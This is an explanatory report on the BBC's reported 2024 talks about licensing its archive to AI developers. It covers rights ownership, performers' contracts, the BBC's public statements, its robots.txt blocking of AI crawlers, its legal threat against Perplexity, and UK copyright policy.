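# The BBC's reported talks on licensing its archive to AI developers

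## What is in the BBC's archive and who can license it

The Financial Times reported in March 2024 that the BBC, the United Kingdom's publicly funded broadcaster, was in talks with technology companies about selling access to its archive for training AI models. Training means adjusting a model to fit large amounts of text, sound or video. The BBC replied that it had "no agreement with any organisation" to use the archive to train commercial AI tools.

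### Why the BBC wants other income

Most of the BBC's money comes from the licence fee, a charge on UK households that watch live television or use BBC iPlayer, the BBC's streaming service. (An AI licence, by contrast, is permission for an AI developer to use someone's content, usually for a fee.) The BBC doesn't carry advertising on its UK services or sell subscriptions to them, so it has few ways to replace lost licence-fee income.

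The BBC has lost £1.2 to £1.3 billion of that income over ten years, or about 24% of licence-fee funding, according to Matt Brittin's evidence to MPs in the Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). Brittin, a former Google executive, became the BBC's director-general in May 2026. He attributed about 60% of the loss to government policy, meaning freezes in the price of the licence and costs that ministers had passed to the BBC for viewers over 75 and for the World Service. The other 40% came from households that stopped paying. For years the BBC filled the gap with its cash reserves and dividends from its commercial business, but Brittin said it could no longer do so and had to cut half a billion pounds from its budget.

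Brittin was arguing for a better settlement in the review of the BBC's royal charter, which expires at the end of 2027, so he had good reason to make the BBC's position sound bad. Still, the BBC has a clear motive to sell more. Brittin said he was looking at "all the ways in which we could drive income", and mentioned commercial growth, partnerships, overseas services and the BBC's rights arrangements. He did not mention AI licences in that answer.

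BBC Studios, the BBC's commercial business, makes programmes for the BBC and other broadcasters, sells finished programmes abroad and runs streaming services such as BritBox. It also sells archive footage. In its internal archive policy, the BBC (2025) gives staff three reasons for looking after the collection: its value as a historical record, a legal obligation, and its use as a source of repeats and of income for BBC Studios.

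### The archive in figures

Later coverage repeated a description from the Financial Times article, "almost 80 years of audio and video archive" along with a huge archive of text online. The 80 years are approximate, because the BBC, in a 2022 tender for digitising its audio tapes, dated the oldest recordings among them to the 1930s. When the BBC (2022) advertised for a company to store the physical collection, it counted about 10.2 million items, which took up 74 kilometres of storage in temperature-controlled vaults. An item need not be a whole programme, so the number of programmes can't be worked out from that figure.

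BBC Motion Gallery, which licenses BBC footage to other producers, draws on more than one million hours of footage and has around 200,000 clips online, according to *Archive meets the algorithm* (Fry, 2026). Even if every clip ran for five minutes, the clips would total about 17,000 hours, less than 2% of that footage.

So most of this material is out of reach of a crawler, a program that automatically visits and copies web pages. Producers making programmes for the BBC have to apply even to search the archive. The BBC's *Archive, rights and clearances* requires them to give a reason and name an executive producer, and those approved get eight weeks of access. Some of the collection was not in digital form when the BBC issued its 2022 tender, which covered three years of work on "a large collection of audio tapes". However, the BBC's archive policy requires programme makers to deliver a full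 recording with descriptive metadata, the labels people use to find it again. These labels would be valuable to a developer because a model that learns from video or sound usually needs accompanying text.

Clause 69 of the Framework Agreement between the BBC and the government, which accompanies the royal charter, requires the BBC to maintain an archive representative of what it has broadcast and to store it safely. The BBC must give the public reasonable opportunities to visit the archive and to view or listen to its material, and may charge for this. If the BBC decides not to preserve something, it must offer the material free to other archives before destroying or selling it. The clause contains no rule for or against AI licences. In October 2025 a minister, Ian Murray, told Parliament that decisions on how the BBC meets the duty "are a matter for the BBC" (reproduced in Parallel Parliament's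 *BBC*, 2025). He was answering a question about digitisation, but the same principle probably applies to licensing copies.

### From clips to training data

Footage is ordinarily licensed clip by clip. A documentary producer finds a shot, tells the seller on which platforms, in which countries and for how long the film will appear, and pays for those uses. This system developed around television and already suits online video poorly, because a YouTube film may become popular years after its release, when a short licence would have expired. "You can't put the old model into the new model," Dominic Walker of BBC Studios told Fry. BBC Motion Gallery and its partner Getty Images are looking for terms that suit smaller budgets and longer use.

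Licences that cover individual clips for a fixed number of years suit AI training even less well. A developer wants thousands of hours of material, may never show any particular clip on screen, and cannot easily remove a recording from a finished model when the licence ends. Buyer and seller have to agree on what is being licensed before they can price such a deal.

A licence might grant only permission to train. A developer that had already copied a million BBC News pages from the web, for example, would need no files from the BBC. It would be paying for the copyright owner's consent to use those copies, and for the protection from a lawsuit that comes with it.

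A developer might instead pay the BBC to supply files, such as forty years of regional radio that has never been on the open web. The BBC would have to find the tapes, digitise them where necessary, check them for restrictions and hand over the files with their descriptions. The same contract would normally include permission to train, since the files are useless to the developer without it, but much of the price would be for access.

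Developers can also license content for retrieval, in which an AI product fetches current pages when someone asks a question and bases its answer on them. Someone who asks a chatbot about this morning's by-election, for example, needs today's BBC News report, and old recordings won't help. The developer therefore pays for a continuing supply of new articles, and the seller will care about issues that hardly arise in training, such as whether the answer credits the BBC and links to it.

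These distinctions matter because at least one large buyer thinks it should pay for some of this material but not all of it. Roxanne Carter, who leads on intellectual property in Google's government affairs and public policy team, gave evidence to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee on 13 January 2026 (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2026). Carter said that Google should not have to license content that is freely available on the open web in order to train on it, arguing that a model in training analyses patterns across an enormous amount of data to produce new content and is not a database of the works. But Carter also described a developing market for access to archived content, specialised datasets, off-platform material and content whose owners have opted out of training. Asked whether there should be deals for archived or off-platform material, Carter answered "yes, absolutely",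 and mentioned one that Google had made with the publisher Bloomsbury.

On this view, the BBC's archive is worth money to a developer and its open web pages are not, or not for training. The view depends on a disputed premise, that copying for training needs no permission. Guy Gadney, who runs the British AI studio Charismatic.ai and sat beside Carter, said that anyone who uses another person's copyright material commercially morally owes them payment, and that the law was too unclear to settle the point. The committee's chair, Baroness Keeley, put to Carter a complaint from earlier witnesses that if Google will not pay, nobody else will. Carter also asked Parliament for a new copyright exception for commercial text and data mining, and argued that it would bring more access deals because companies would know what they were paying for. Google would gain from such an exception. But it also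 expects to pay for files it cannot otherwise get, even though it denies needing a licence to train, and this part of the evidence is more believable because it goes against Google's interest.

### Who owns the programmes

The BBC can hold a recording without having the right to license it. Brittin told the Culture, Media and Sport Committee on 8 July 2026 that the BBC does not control the rights to most of the content it airs. He said this surprised him when he arrived, having grown up when the BBC made everything itself and could exploit the archive as it liked. Later rules created an independent production sector. Samir Shah, the BBC's chair, who used to run a production company, described the arrangement from the producer's side: "The BBC commissions, but I own the rights." The BBC must now give independent producers at least 25% of the time it allots to qualifying television programmes,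 and by the end of 2027 it must open nearly all its other programmes, apart from news, to outside competition.

Brittin's remark was about what the BBC broadcasts now, and he gave no figure. He and Shah were also arguing that the BBC should keep more rights in what it commissions. The remark therefore doesn't show that the BBC lacks the rights to most of its archive. Brittin said the older programmes were made in-house, so outside producers should have fewer claims on them, though performers, writers and composers may have many. He said the BBC makes its news "top to bottom" and spoke of it as content that the BBC owns. Rights are still an obstacle, however. When the committee's chair raised the idea of selling iPlayer to viewers abroad, Brittin said he would love to but rights prevented it. An AI licence for the same programmes would need the agreement of the same owners.

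Under the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, an employer owns the copyright in what its staff write as part of their job unless a contract provides otherwise. The BBC could therefore license the text of an article by staff reporters on the BBC News website without anyone else's permission. It would need permission from many people to license a drama that an independent company made for BBC One.

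| Whose consent? | Staff-written news article | Drama from an independent producer |
|---|---|---|
| The BBC | Yes, as owner of the text | Possibly, while its own licence to show the drama lasts |
| The production company | No | Yes, as owner of the programme |
| A distributor | No | Yes, if it holds the relevant sales rights |
| The writer | No, the employer owns the work | Yes, unless the writer's contract already covers AI use |
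| Actors | No | Yes, on the same condition |
| Composers and musicians | No | Yes, on the same condition |
| Outside suppliers | Yes, for agency photographs or freelance passages | Yes, for any clips, pictures or recorded songs in the drama |

Any real case would depend on the contracts, which give the BBC an interest even in programmes it does not own. The BBC's framework with Pact, the trade body for independent producers, published in the BBC's *Business and contractual information*, includes a policy on requests for the BBC's consent to the commercial use of clips in the UK during its licence period. The BBC's (2018) commissioning terms require the producer or its distributor to report sales, and they give the BBC a share of distribution receipts. A producer that sold an AI licence for its drama might therefore owe the BBC part of the proceeds, if an AI licence counts as distribution.

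### What performers have agreed to

Performers' contracts vary as much as ownership does. Under its agreement with the Musicians' Union, the BBC (2023) can pay one type of fee to use a recording "for all purposes in all media throughout the world in perpetuity", with no further payment. The BBC could argue that this wording covers AI training on the musicians' performances, but the composer's copyright is separate.

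The *BBC/Equity Television Agreement* (2025), between the BBC and the performers' union Equity, sets out which uses an actor's fee covers and what each further use costs. For one of the BBC's smaller channels, the fee can cover 36 broadcasts within five years. For a programme that the UKTV channels commission, four broadcasts beyond the initial allowance cost 15% of a base fee. According to the agreement's two-sentence appendix on generative AI, the BBC and Equity "are discussing terms", and whatever they agree will apply to contracts made under the agreement. The *BBC Equity Audio Agreement 2024 25* has the same wording for radio and other audio work. This wording leaves open what happens to performances recorded under earlier contracts, which account for nearly all of the drama in the archive.

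The performers' union Equity wants consent requirements for AI to cover older work too. In early 2025 it wrote to the heads of the BBC, ITV, Disney and other companies asking that the "historical, current and future use" of members' work always rest on informed consent. Televisual's *Equity to ballot members on AI protections* reports that Equity also told independent producers that neither they, content owners nor third parties should use performers' data for AI training without informed consent. An open letter from actors, printed in Televisual's *Actors call on Pact for AI protections*, called the training provisions "a red line". The British Equity Collecting Society, which collects payments for performers, argued in BECS's *The Government published its long awaited report on copyright and AI yesterday* that performers do not usually control how others exploit the programmes they appear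 in, so they need a separate right to decide on AI use and to receive fair payment for it.

The BBC has not publicly accepted or rejected that demand. A spokeswoman quoted in *BBC ITV fail to negotiate AI safeguards in new contracts* said the BBC was still in discussions with Equity, "guided by our AI principles", outside the normal negotiations over the union's agreements.

Equity got further with Pact. *Equity secures AI protections for performers* (Creamer, 2026) reported on 17 November that the union had secured collective AI protections in UK film and television, subject to a members' vote. *UK Equity Members Covered by Pact Film and TV Deals to Vote* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes the offer as a three-year package of higher minimum fees and rules on digital replicas, which are computer-made copies of a performer's voice or likeness. Digital replicas are a separate issue from training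 AI on old programmes. Equity recommended acceptance, and nearly 8,000 members had until 30 November to vote.

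## What was reported about the talks and what the BBC said

The BBC announced that it wanted agreements with AI developers more than five months before the Financial Times reported any talks. The announcement came in a post by Rhodri Talfan Davies on 5 October 2023. Talfan Davies was then the BBC's director of nations, responsible for its operations outside London, and also led its response to generative AI, the kind of AI that produces text, images, sound or video on request. (Tim Davie, whose name is confusingly similar, was the director-general at the time.)

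*Some suggestions to improve robots.txt* (Needham and O'Hanlon, 2024), a paper by two BBC staff members for an internet-standards workshop, quoted the main passage. In it, the BBC said it did not believe that scraping its content without permission to train generative AI was in the public interest, and that it wanted to agree "a more structured and sustainable approach with technology companies".

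A named executive is speaking for the BBC here, so the policy is not in doubt. The BBC objected to copying without permission, which leaves open the possibility that it would permit some copying. But the passage mentions neither money nor the archive, and a "structured" approach might have meant paid licences, common rules for crawlers, or both. DailyAI's *BBC blocks ChatGPT bot, explores Gen AI to create content* (2023) reported four days later that the BBC had also blocked the crawlers of OpenAI and Common Crawl, a non-profit that publishes a huge free copy of the web.

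Talfan Davies also announced three principles, listed in TVBEurope's *BBC details first plans for generative AI use*: to act in the public's best interests, to prioritise talent and creativity, and to be open with audiences when AI has helped to make something. Under the second, the BBC promised to consider the rights of artists and rights holders. These are the "AI principles" that the BBC's spokeswoman later cited when asked about the discussions with Equity. The BBC wrote them for its own use of AI, and they don't cover whether it may sell content for use in other people's AI.

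### The question in the House of Lords

On 5 March 2024 Talfan Davies and two BBC News executives appeared before the Lords Communications and Digital Committee. *The future of news* (2024) is the transcript of that session. Lord Knight of Weymouth asked how the BBC would deal with bias in the data used to train AI. Talfan Davies replied that the BBC would be very cautious with the existing foundation models until it had confidence in their output. Foundation models are large general-purpose models on which many products are built.

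Lord Knight then suggested that the BBC had no ambition to build its own foundation model from its "glorious impartial news content". Talfan Davies said that the BBC's research and development team was looking at this, and at "whether we might do that in partnership or unilaterally". The BBC would also have to work out the cost.

In the transcript, "in partnership" refers to building a BBC model with somebody's help, though out of context it could be read as a hint about licensing. Nobody on the committee asked about selling data, and Talfan Davies didn't raise it. His answer establishes on the record that the BBC was considering its own model and might want a partner.

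Talfan Davies also said that the BBC held "almost 80 years of audio and video in its archive" and a huge text archive online. He was describing what a BBC model might learn from, though later coverage used nearly the same words for what the BBC might sell.

### The Financial Times report

On 21 March the Financial Times, citing unnamed people, reported that the BBC was in talks with technology companies about selling access to its archive as training data. It also reported that the BBC was separately considering training its own model to help its journalists write and source stories. *BBC in talks to sell archive to tech companies* (Robson, 2024) summarised both projects the same day.

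Amazon is the only possible buyer named in accounts of the article. According to Robson, the newspaper's sources said that Amazon was one of the companies that "had met with the broadcaster". The meeting could have been a first pitch or a late round of contract negotiations. Some coverage made stronger claims. The Asia Business Daily's *BBC Plans AI Development... Discussing Content Deal with Amazon* described the BBC as "negotiating" with Amazon and others over the training of general-purpose models. The line above Robson's story said that the BBC was following other media companies "in selling archival content", although the story reported only talks.

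The sources' account is plausible. Robson pointed out that the French newspaper Le Monde had recently agreed to let OpenAI train on its back catalogue, so there was a market for such archives. The BBC also needed the money. Talfan Davies had told the Lords that the licence-fee freeze and the latest settlement had left the corporation about £400 million short.

The Financial Times added that BBC executives feared AI companies were already using their content, a concern that CyberMaterial's *The BBC is Working on AI Models* (2024) also linked to the two projects. Such use would give the BBC a reason to seek a deal quickly, since it was being paid nothing for it. It would also weaken the BBC's bargaining position in selling web articles, though not recordings that have never been online.

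The report therefore provides limited evidence of the talks. A serious newspaper had more than one source for them, and it distinguished the talks from the in-house model. But the sources were anonymous, and outsiders can't tell whether they attended the meetings or heard about them from colleagues.

### The BBC's reply

Reuters asked the BBC about both parts of the story. James reports in *Britain's BBC considers building in-house AI model* that a spokesperson confirmed the first part, that the BBC was looking at developing a large language model, the type of model behind chatbots, from text-based content. Only the BBC would have access to the model's output. This plan is narrower than the one in Robson's summary, in which the model would learn from the television and radio archive.

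The BBC said it had "no agreement with any organisation to use its archive to train" the large language models that power commercial generative AI tools. That statement is consistent with the report of talks about selling access, because the BBC could have been negotiating without having reached an agreement.

The BBC did not deny the talks, which makes them somewhat more likely but doesn't confirm them. If there had been no talks, the BBC could easily have said so, and it had just readily confirmed the other half of the story. But press offices often decline to discuss commercial conversations whether or not any are going on.

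The wording is narrow in other ways too. It covers only the present, so it doesn't rule out an earlier deal that had lapsed or a later one. It covers training but not retrieval. It refers to other organisations' language models, which would leave out a BBC model built with a partner and perhaps a model that generates video. There is no evidence of a secret contract that the wording would fail to cover. It is probably narrow because a press officer was answering that day's story, which was about training.

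The BBC added that it was looking at issues such as bias in these models, and at how it could address them "either in partnership or unilaterally". Talfan Davies had told the Lords something very similar about a BBC model, but James printed this statement as part of the reply about selling access. It could mean that the BBC saw supplying its journalism to other developers as one way to make their models less biased. That would be a public-service argument for a licence, but the BBC did not make it explicitly, and the spokesperson may have been reusing an approved line.

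### Davie's speech on pilots

Tim Davie spoke to the Royal Television Society on 26 March, five days after the Financial Times report about Amazon. According to TVBEurope, he said the BBC was running "BBC-specific pilots" with several large technology companies. The timing could make this look like confirmation of the report by the BBC's leadership.

Davie was talking about using AI tools, not selling training data. He said "we will be deploying the most promising ones in coming months", which describes tools the BBC had tried out, since a broadcaster would sign or announce a data sale rather than deploy it. His examples were also tools: checking facts across sources and moving the BBC's best content between media and languages. He wanted the BBC to use AI "on our terms" without giving up creative control.

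Talfan Davies had already told the Lords that the BBC had about a dozen AI pilot projects under way. AI might suggest headlines, for example, but a human editor would still be responsible for whatever the BBC published. TVBEurope described another project that would quickly turn live radio sports commentary into text.

Some companies that supply such tools, including Amazon, also train foundation models, so the BBC may have been talking to the same company as both a customer and a seller. If the Financial Times's sources were well informed, they would have known whether the meetings they described were about buying tools or selling content. The quoted remarks from Davie's speech don't clarify this, because they name no company and don't mention selling content.

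### The record in 2025

The BBC's policy on scraping did not change after the report. In August 2024, Needham and O'Hanlon still quoted the 2023 passage as the BBC's position, and Talfan Davies repeated the objection in a post on 16 January 2025. He also wrote that the BBC was developing its own language models, which it had been "looking at" the previous March. He did not mention selling access to the archive.

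In its annual plan, published on 31 March 2025, the BBC promised to "open up a new conversation with the leading AI technology providers" about accuracy. Tobitt (2025), in *BBC to ‘open up conversation’ with AI providers and invest further*, explained that BBC researchers had found at least some issues in nine out of ten chatbot answers about the news, and significant issues in half. The BBC wanted AI companies and other news organisations to help it find solutions. Such a conversation could lead to a licence, for instance if a developer wanted reliable BBC articles for retrieval, but the BBC didn't say it was seeking one.

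Tobitt, a trade journalist, also reported that the BBC had signed no licensing or technology partnership with any AI company. Her claim is much broader than the BBC's denial of March 2024 because it isn't limited to the archive, training or language models, but she did not attribute it to the BBC. Several British publishers had signed deals by then, including The Guardian, the owner of The Times and The Sun, and the Financial Times itself.

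The same plan shows how the BBC handled another idea for raising money, which was to place adverts around some of its podcasts on outside platforms in the UK. Rivals had objected, and the BBC announced that it had ruled the idea out. Tobitt's article reports no decision for or against selling access to the archive.

In June 2025 the BBC sent a letter to Perplexity, an AI company whose product answers questions with material from the web. IBC reported that the BBC was seeking financial compensation for content Perplexity had already used. The BBC had never taken such action against an AI company before. The demand was a legal threat and doesn't show that the two were discussing a licence.

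Davie and Samir Shah, the BBC's chair, were not asked about AI licences and did not mention them when they gave evidence on 9 September 2025 for the Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *The work of the BBC* (2025). AI came up a few times over the hearing's 118 numbered questions, once in connection with job cuts and once when Shah remarked on how much money streaming companies were investing in it.

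Two of the exchanges came close to the subject. Bayo Alaba MP asked how BBC Studios would meet its ambition of doubling in size by 2027–28. Davie talked about owning more programme rights, BritBox in the United States, a new subscription on BBC.com, audio and factual documentaries. Later the committee's chair, Caroline Dinenage, asked whether the BBC was making enough of its old programmes. Davie said everyone thought the BBC might be "sitting on a gold mine" with its archive, but that the difficulty was making money from it. He thought new technology might open up possibilities, and named one, "searchability".

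Davie's evidence suggests that archive licensing was not a leading part of the BBC's commercial plans in September 2025. He spoke as if nobody had yet found a way to make money from the deep archive, and he did not hint at a large deal, as he might have done if one had been close to signature. But MPs had not asked him about AI, and a chief executive would not normally disclose a live negotiation at a public hearing, so we can infer little from his evidence about whether talks were continuing. No news organisation appears to have reported fresh talks about selling the archive that year.

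### In-house model, outside tools and training access

Headlines about the BBC and AI companies have covered three kinds of arrangement, which differ in who trains a model on BBC material and who normally pays whom.

| | In-house model | Pilots of suppliers' tools | Sale of training access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who trains on BBC content | The BBC, possibly with a partner | No one, unless the contract allows the supplier to | The technology company |
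| Who uses the result | The BBC | BBC staff, and audiences in some trials | The company and its customers |
| Who normally pays | The BBC | The BBC | The technology company |
| Source for it in March 2024 | Talfan Davies and a BBC spokesperson, on the record | Talfan Davies and Davie, on the record | Unnamed people cited by the Financial Times |

The BBC could pursue the first two without licensing anything to a developer, and Fortune (2024) reported that both were under way in April 2024. The BBC's researchers were fine-tuning an open-source language model, which means they took a model anyone can download and trained it a little further on the BBC's own data. The model's maker need not see that data, so the BBC did not have to sell it. Staff in editorial, legal and other teams could also try ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and the video tool Runway.

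A company could gain training access to the BBC's archive without anyone calling it a sale. If the BBC built a model with a technology company, the partner might ask to keep what the model had learned, or accept access to the archive in place of a fee. A supplier testing a tool on BBC recordings might want to use them to improve its own models. Only the contracts would show such arrangements. The spokesperson's assurance that the output of an in-house model would stay within the BBC answers part of this concern, but it doesn't cover what a partner might do with the text put into the model.

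## Why the BBC blocked AI crawlers while seeking agreements

The BBC had blocked some AI crawlers by October 2023, months before the report that it was talking to Amazon and others about its archive. It has blocked more since.

### How the block works

A website gives instructions to crawlers in a public text file called robots.txt. To turn away GPTBot, the crawler with which OpenAI collects training data, the file needs two lines:

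```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
```

The first line names the crawler, and the slash in the second stands for the whole site. According to DevHut's *Robots.txt and Blocking AI Bots*, a compliant crawler fetches this file when it visits, checks for rules that match its name and works out which pages it may copy. Here GPTBot may copy none, so it leaves. A crawler whose operator ignores the file can still copy pages, because the two lines don't prevent access. IPTC (2025), the technical standards body of the news media, calls robots.txt "only a recommendation".

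AI companies often run separate crawlers for training and for retrieval. OpenAI, for example, uses GPTBot to collect training data and ChatGPT-User to fetch a page when someone asks ChatGPT a question. A news site that blocked GPTBot but allowed ChatGPT-User would keep its articles out of OpenAI's future training data, but ChatGPT could still read and link to its latest reports.

The BBC blocks AI crawlers that gather training data as well as those that fetch pages for live answers. BuzzStream's *Which News Sites Block AI Crawlers in 2025?* covered 11 crawlers, of which six collect training data, four fetch pages for live answers and one builds Perplexity's search index. In *Eight in ten of world's biggest news websites now block AI training*, Tobitt (2026) reported in January that bbc.co.uk and bbc.com blocked all 11, including crawlers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Apple, Google, Perplexity and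 Common Crawl. About a third of the 50 biggest news sites also blocked all 11.

A publisher can use the name Google-Extended to keep its pages out of Google's chatbot, Gemini, and the BBC does so. But this does not affect AI Overviews, the summaries above Google's search results, because Google makes those from pages it collects for ordinary search. When Tobitt wrote, a publisher could leave AI Overviews only by blocking Google's search crawler as well, and few news sites can do without the traffic from Google search.

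### What the block can't do

BBC staff members Needham and O'Hanlon pointed out in a 2024 workshop paper that robots.txt requires publishers to watch for each new AI crawler and block it by name. Until someone at the BBC notices a new crawler and adds it to the file, it can copy the whole site without breaking any rule there. Crawlers also identify themselves, so an operator can easily use a false name. They also wrote that some AI companies had published instructions for blocking their crawlers and then apparently kept collecting pages from sites that followed those instructions.

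Needham and O'Hanlon wanted publishers to be able to give permission by purpose, for example by allowing all crawlers to index their pages for search but not to use them for training. The BBC would no longer need to list crawlers by name, though it would still depend on operators being honest about what they were doing. The paper therefore said that any technical solution would need legal backing.

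A bill before Parliament would deal with the false names by requiring crawlers that visit UK websites to declare who runs them, how to contact the operator and what the content is for, as *Guardian and Sun agree on ban for deceptive AI bots* (Tobitt, 2026) explained in October. The heads or editors of eight national newspapers asked the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, to support it. The Conservative MP Damian Hinds put the bill forward as a private member's bill, so it has a poor chance of passing without government backing.

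Publishers can also use a firewall, which refuses to send pages to crawlers that it recognises. IPTC recommends one, and notes that a publisher can make exceptions for AI companies that have bought a licence. However, someone has to keep the firewall's list of crawlers up to date, and a mistake may shut out a search engine. *More News Sites Default To Blocking AI Crawlers* (Southern, 2026) reports that Reuters and Time now block AI crawlers by default and admit only those they have approved. This also keeps out unknown crawlers, provided the site can tell that they are crawlers.

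None of these measures removes copies already taken. If Common Crawl copied a BBC article in 2019, a rule the BBC wrote in 2023 doesn't delete it from Common Crawl's files, or from the files of any developer that downloaded them. Anthony Katsur, who runs the online advertising standards body IAB Tech Lab, told publishers in London in January 2026 that it was "never too late to block", because AI products have to keep returning for fresh pages. The BBC's block therefore probably does more for the value of its future news than for the value of its old web pages, while recordings that have never been online don't need it.

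### Why a seller would block

Katsur gave the usual commercial reason for blocking: "no marketplace has ever been created when things are given away for free". A developer that can copy BBC News every hour at no cost has little reason to pay for it. By this argument, the BBC has to refuse free access before it can charge, so the block and the search for agreements are part of the same policy. Harry Clarkson-Bennett of The Telegraph similarly said that most publishers block these crawlers because AI companies won't pay.

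Other publishers block AI crawlers while licensing content to AI developers. The Wall Street Journal also blocked all 11 crawlers in BuzzStream's study, including three that belong to OpenAI. Yet its owner, News Corp, has licensed content to OpenAI in a deal reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years, according to Press Gazette's *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest* (2026). A publisher that blocks crawlers can still supply a paying customer through a private feed or a firewall exception. So the BBC's block is not evidence that it had given up on a deal.

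It is harder to show that blocking leads to deals. The Independent allowed all 11 crawlers and still has an agreement with Perplexity. One publisher's block may also achieve little when a developer can get the same news from many other sites. Katsur suggested that publishers "link arms" and block crawlers together, even if only for 72 hours.

Many news publishers already block AI crawlers, though they have not coordinated. BuzzStream found that 79% of almost 100 leading news sites in the UK and the US blocked at least one training crawler, and that 71% blocked crawlers used for retrieval. In February 2024, 61 of the 106 biggest news sites in the two countries were blocking at least one AI crawler. The Reuters Institute found that 48% of the most widely used news sites in ten countries blocked OpenAI at the end of 2023. News publishers are unusual in this, since only about 21% of the 1,000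 most popular websites of all kinds had any rule for GPTBot in July 2025, according to Calvano (2025), in *AI Bots and Robots.txt*.

### Missing from the answers

The case against the block is that the BBC exists to inform the public, and a growing share of the public gets its news from chatbots. A newspaper that stays out of ChatGPT is withholding its own product, but UK households have already paid for BBC News through the licence fee.

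The Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a think tank, measured the effect in October and November 2025. It put 100 news questions, which another AI model had generated at random, to ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Google Search with its AI Overviews. It turned personalisation off and analysed more than 2,500 links that the tools gave as sources within their answers. Google produced an AI Overview for only 61 of the questions. IPPR's *Revealed* (2026) gives these results:

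| Tool | Answers citing the BBC | Answers citing The Guardian |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | None | 58% |
| Gemini | None | 53% |
| Perplexity | 36% | Not given |
| AI Overviews | 52.5% | Not given |

IPPR's headline was that ChatGPT drew more on GB News, Al Jazeera and Marie Claire than on the BBC. GB News appeared in 3% of ChatGPT's answers, or about three answers out of 100, and the press release doesn't include figures for the other two. The comparison is true, but the difference is small enough that a second run with different questions might have changed the order of the minor sources. Chance is much less likely to explain the score of zero for the BBC, the country's most widely used news source.

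OpenAI's response also points to the block as the cause. In City AM's *BBC left out of ChatGPT AI news sources*, a spokesperson said the company respected "the choice of publishers like BBC News" not to allow their content in ChatGPT's responses. Neither City AM nor Tobitt (2026), in *AI answers cite ‘narrow range’ of top newsbrands*, quoted a reply from the BBC.

The results were perverse for the BBC. It disappeared from ChatGPT, whose owner respected the block, and from Gemini, which Google lets publishers opt out of. It was the most-cited news source on Perplexity, even though it had blocked Perplexity's crawlers and threatened to sue the company. It also ranked first in AI Overviews, which it couldn't leave without harming its place in Google's search results.

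ChatGPT would probably cite the BBC at least sometimes if the BBC lifted its block, judging by how often AI Overviews cited it. But GB News allowed every crawler in BuzzStream's study and appeared in only 3% of ChatGPT's answers, while The Telegraph blocked them all and appeared in 4%. The Guardian, which appeared far more often than either, has a licence agreement with OpenAI. IPPR raised the possibility that such agreements influence which sources a chatbot cites, although its experiment couldn't separate the effect of payment from that of the quality or quantity of The Guardian's journalism. If payment does matter, the BBC might gain little by opening its site without a deal.

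More citations would not always serve the public either. The BBC's researchers had found that chatbots often misreport the news, and a BBC link may make a mistake seem more credible. IPPR called for AI companies to pay for news through collective licences, and for public funding of an AI news service led by the BBC.

The public-service objection is strongest against the block on retrieval. The BBC could block GPTBot but allow ChatGPT-User, which would let ChatGPT's users see its reports without offering its pages for training. It may have decided that current news is what it could sell for retrieval, or that it can't trust chatbots to report the news accurately. It has not publicly explained why it blocks both bots.

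### The threat to sue Perplexity

The BBC can threaten legal action when it believes a company has ignored its block, as it did with Perplexity. The Financial Times reported on 20 June 2025 that the BBC had written to Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, and the BBC confirmed the report to Reuters, according to The Sun (Malaysia)'s *BBC threatens legal action against AI startup Perplexity over content scraping*.

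In the letter, the BBC alleged that Perplexity's "default AI model" had been "trained using BBC content" and that the chatbot reproduced some BBC material word for word. The BBC said it had disallowed two of Perplexity's crawlers but that the company was "clearly not respecting robots.txt", according to its own news report. It called this copyright infringement and a breach of its terms of use. It also complained that inaccurate summaries damaged its reputation with licence-fee payers, and that Perplexity's product competed with its services by reducing people's need to visit them.

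The BBC wanted Perplexity to stop using its content, delete the copies it held and propose financial compensation for what it had already used. Otherwise the BBC might seek an injunction, a court order to stop. Any company considering a licence would want to know that copying without permission could also cost it money.

The Guardian's *BBC threatens legal action against AI startup over content scraping* (2025) reported that Perplexity called the claims "manipulative and opportunistic" and said the BBC misunderstood technology, the internet and intellectual property law. Perplexity also accused the BBC of trying to preserve "Google's illegal monopoly", without explaining the connection. Its more substantial defence was that it doesn't build foundation models and so doesn't use websites to pre-train them. That answers part of the allegation about training, but not whether Perplexity copied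 BBC pages for retrieval and repeated them verbatim.

In IPPR's experiment, four or five months after the letter, Perplexity still cited the BBC in more than a third of its answers. This doesn't prove that Perplexity's own crawlers were accessing the site. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, has accused Perplexity of using undeclared crawlers to get around blocks. Perplexity says it respects robots.txt. It says it also works with outside companies' crawlers and has changed its agreements so that those companies respect the file too. If one of those companies had fetched the BBC's pages, both the BBC's complaint and Perplexity's statement about its own crawlers could be accurate.

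The BBC had not sued Perplexity by the end of May 2026, when Press Gazette's register still described the dispute as "not formal legal action" and listed no settlement or licence between them. The New York Times, the Chicago Tribune, Encyclopaedia Britannica and Japan's Yomiuri Shimbun had already sued Perplexity, and CNN did so on 29 May after failing to agree a deal. Perplexity has paid some other publishers. It signed agreements with Gannett and Le Monde, and set up a $42.5 million pool to share among publishers whose work its Comet browser uses, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. The BBC could point to those payments in any negotiation.

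### Copyright and the BBC's bargaining position

The BBC's threat was credible only because the law may require permission to copy its articles. UK law lets people mine text and data for non-commercial research, but it has no such exception for commercial use. A developer that trains a commercial model in the UK on BBC articles without a licence therefore risks a lawsuit.

In December 2024 the government proposed to change this. Its consultation set out four options: leave the law unchanged, require licences in all cases, allow data mining generally, or allow it unless the owner objected. The government preferred the last, an opt-out exception. The BBC could still have refused, presumably through robots.txt or something like it, but the weaknesses Needham and O'Hanlon described would then have had legal consequences, because any developer might have been allowed to train on a page the BBC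 had failed to protect in time. The unpublished recordings would have kept more of their value because, as Carter told the Lords, a developer still has to pay for files it can't reach.

The BBC joined ITV, Channel 4, Sky, Pact and several large producers in urging the government to back down, Broadcast reported in *Banijay, All3Media, BBC, ITV and Channel 4 among those calling for greater safeguards*. At a media conference in 2025, a few weeks before the letter to Perplexity became public, Davie warned that the industry would be "in crisis" if it continued to drift. He asked for quick decisions to protect intellectual property, "where the value is".

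Most people who answered the consultation agreed with the broadcasters. Among those who replied online, 88% wanted licences in all cases and 3% supported the opt-out, according to IPWatchdog's *Respondents to UK AI Consultation Overwhelmingly Want AI Companies to License Copyrighted* (2025). The figures are a poor guide to public opinion, since many respondents were creators and many used campaigners' template letters, but they did show ministers how well organised the opposition was.

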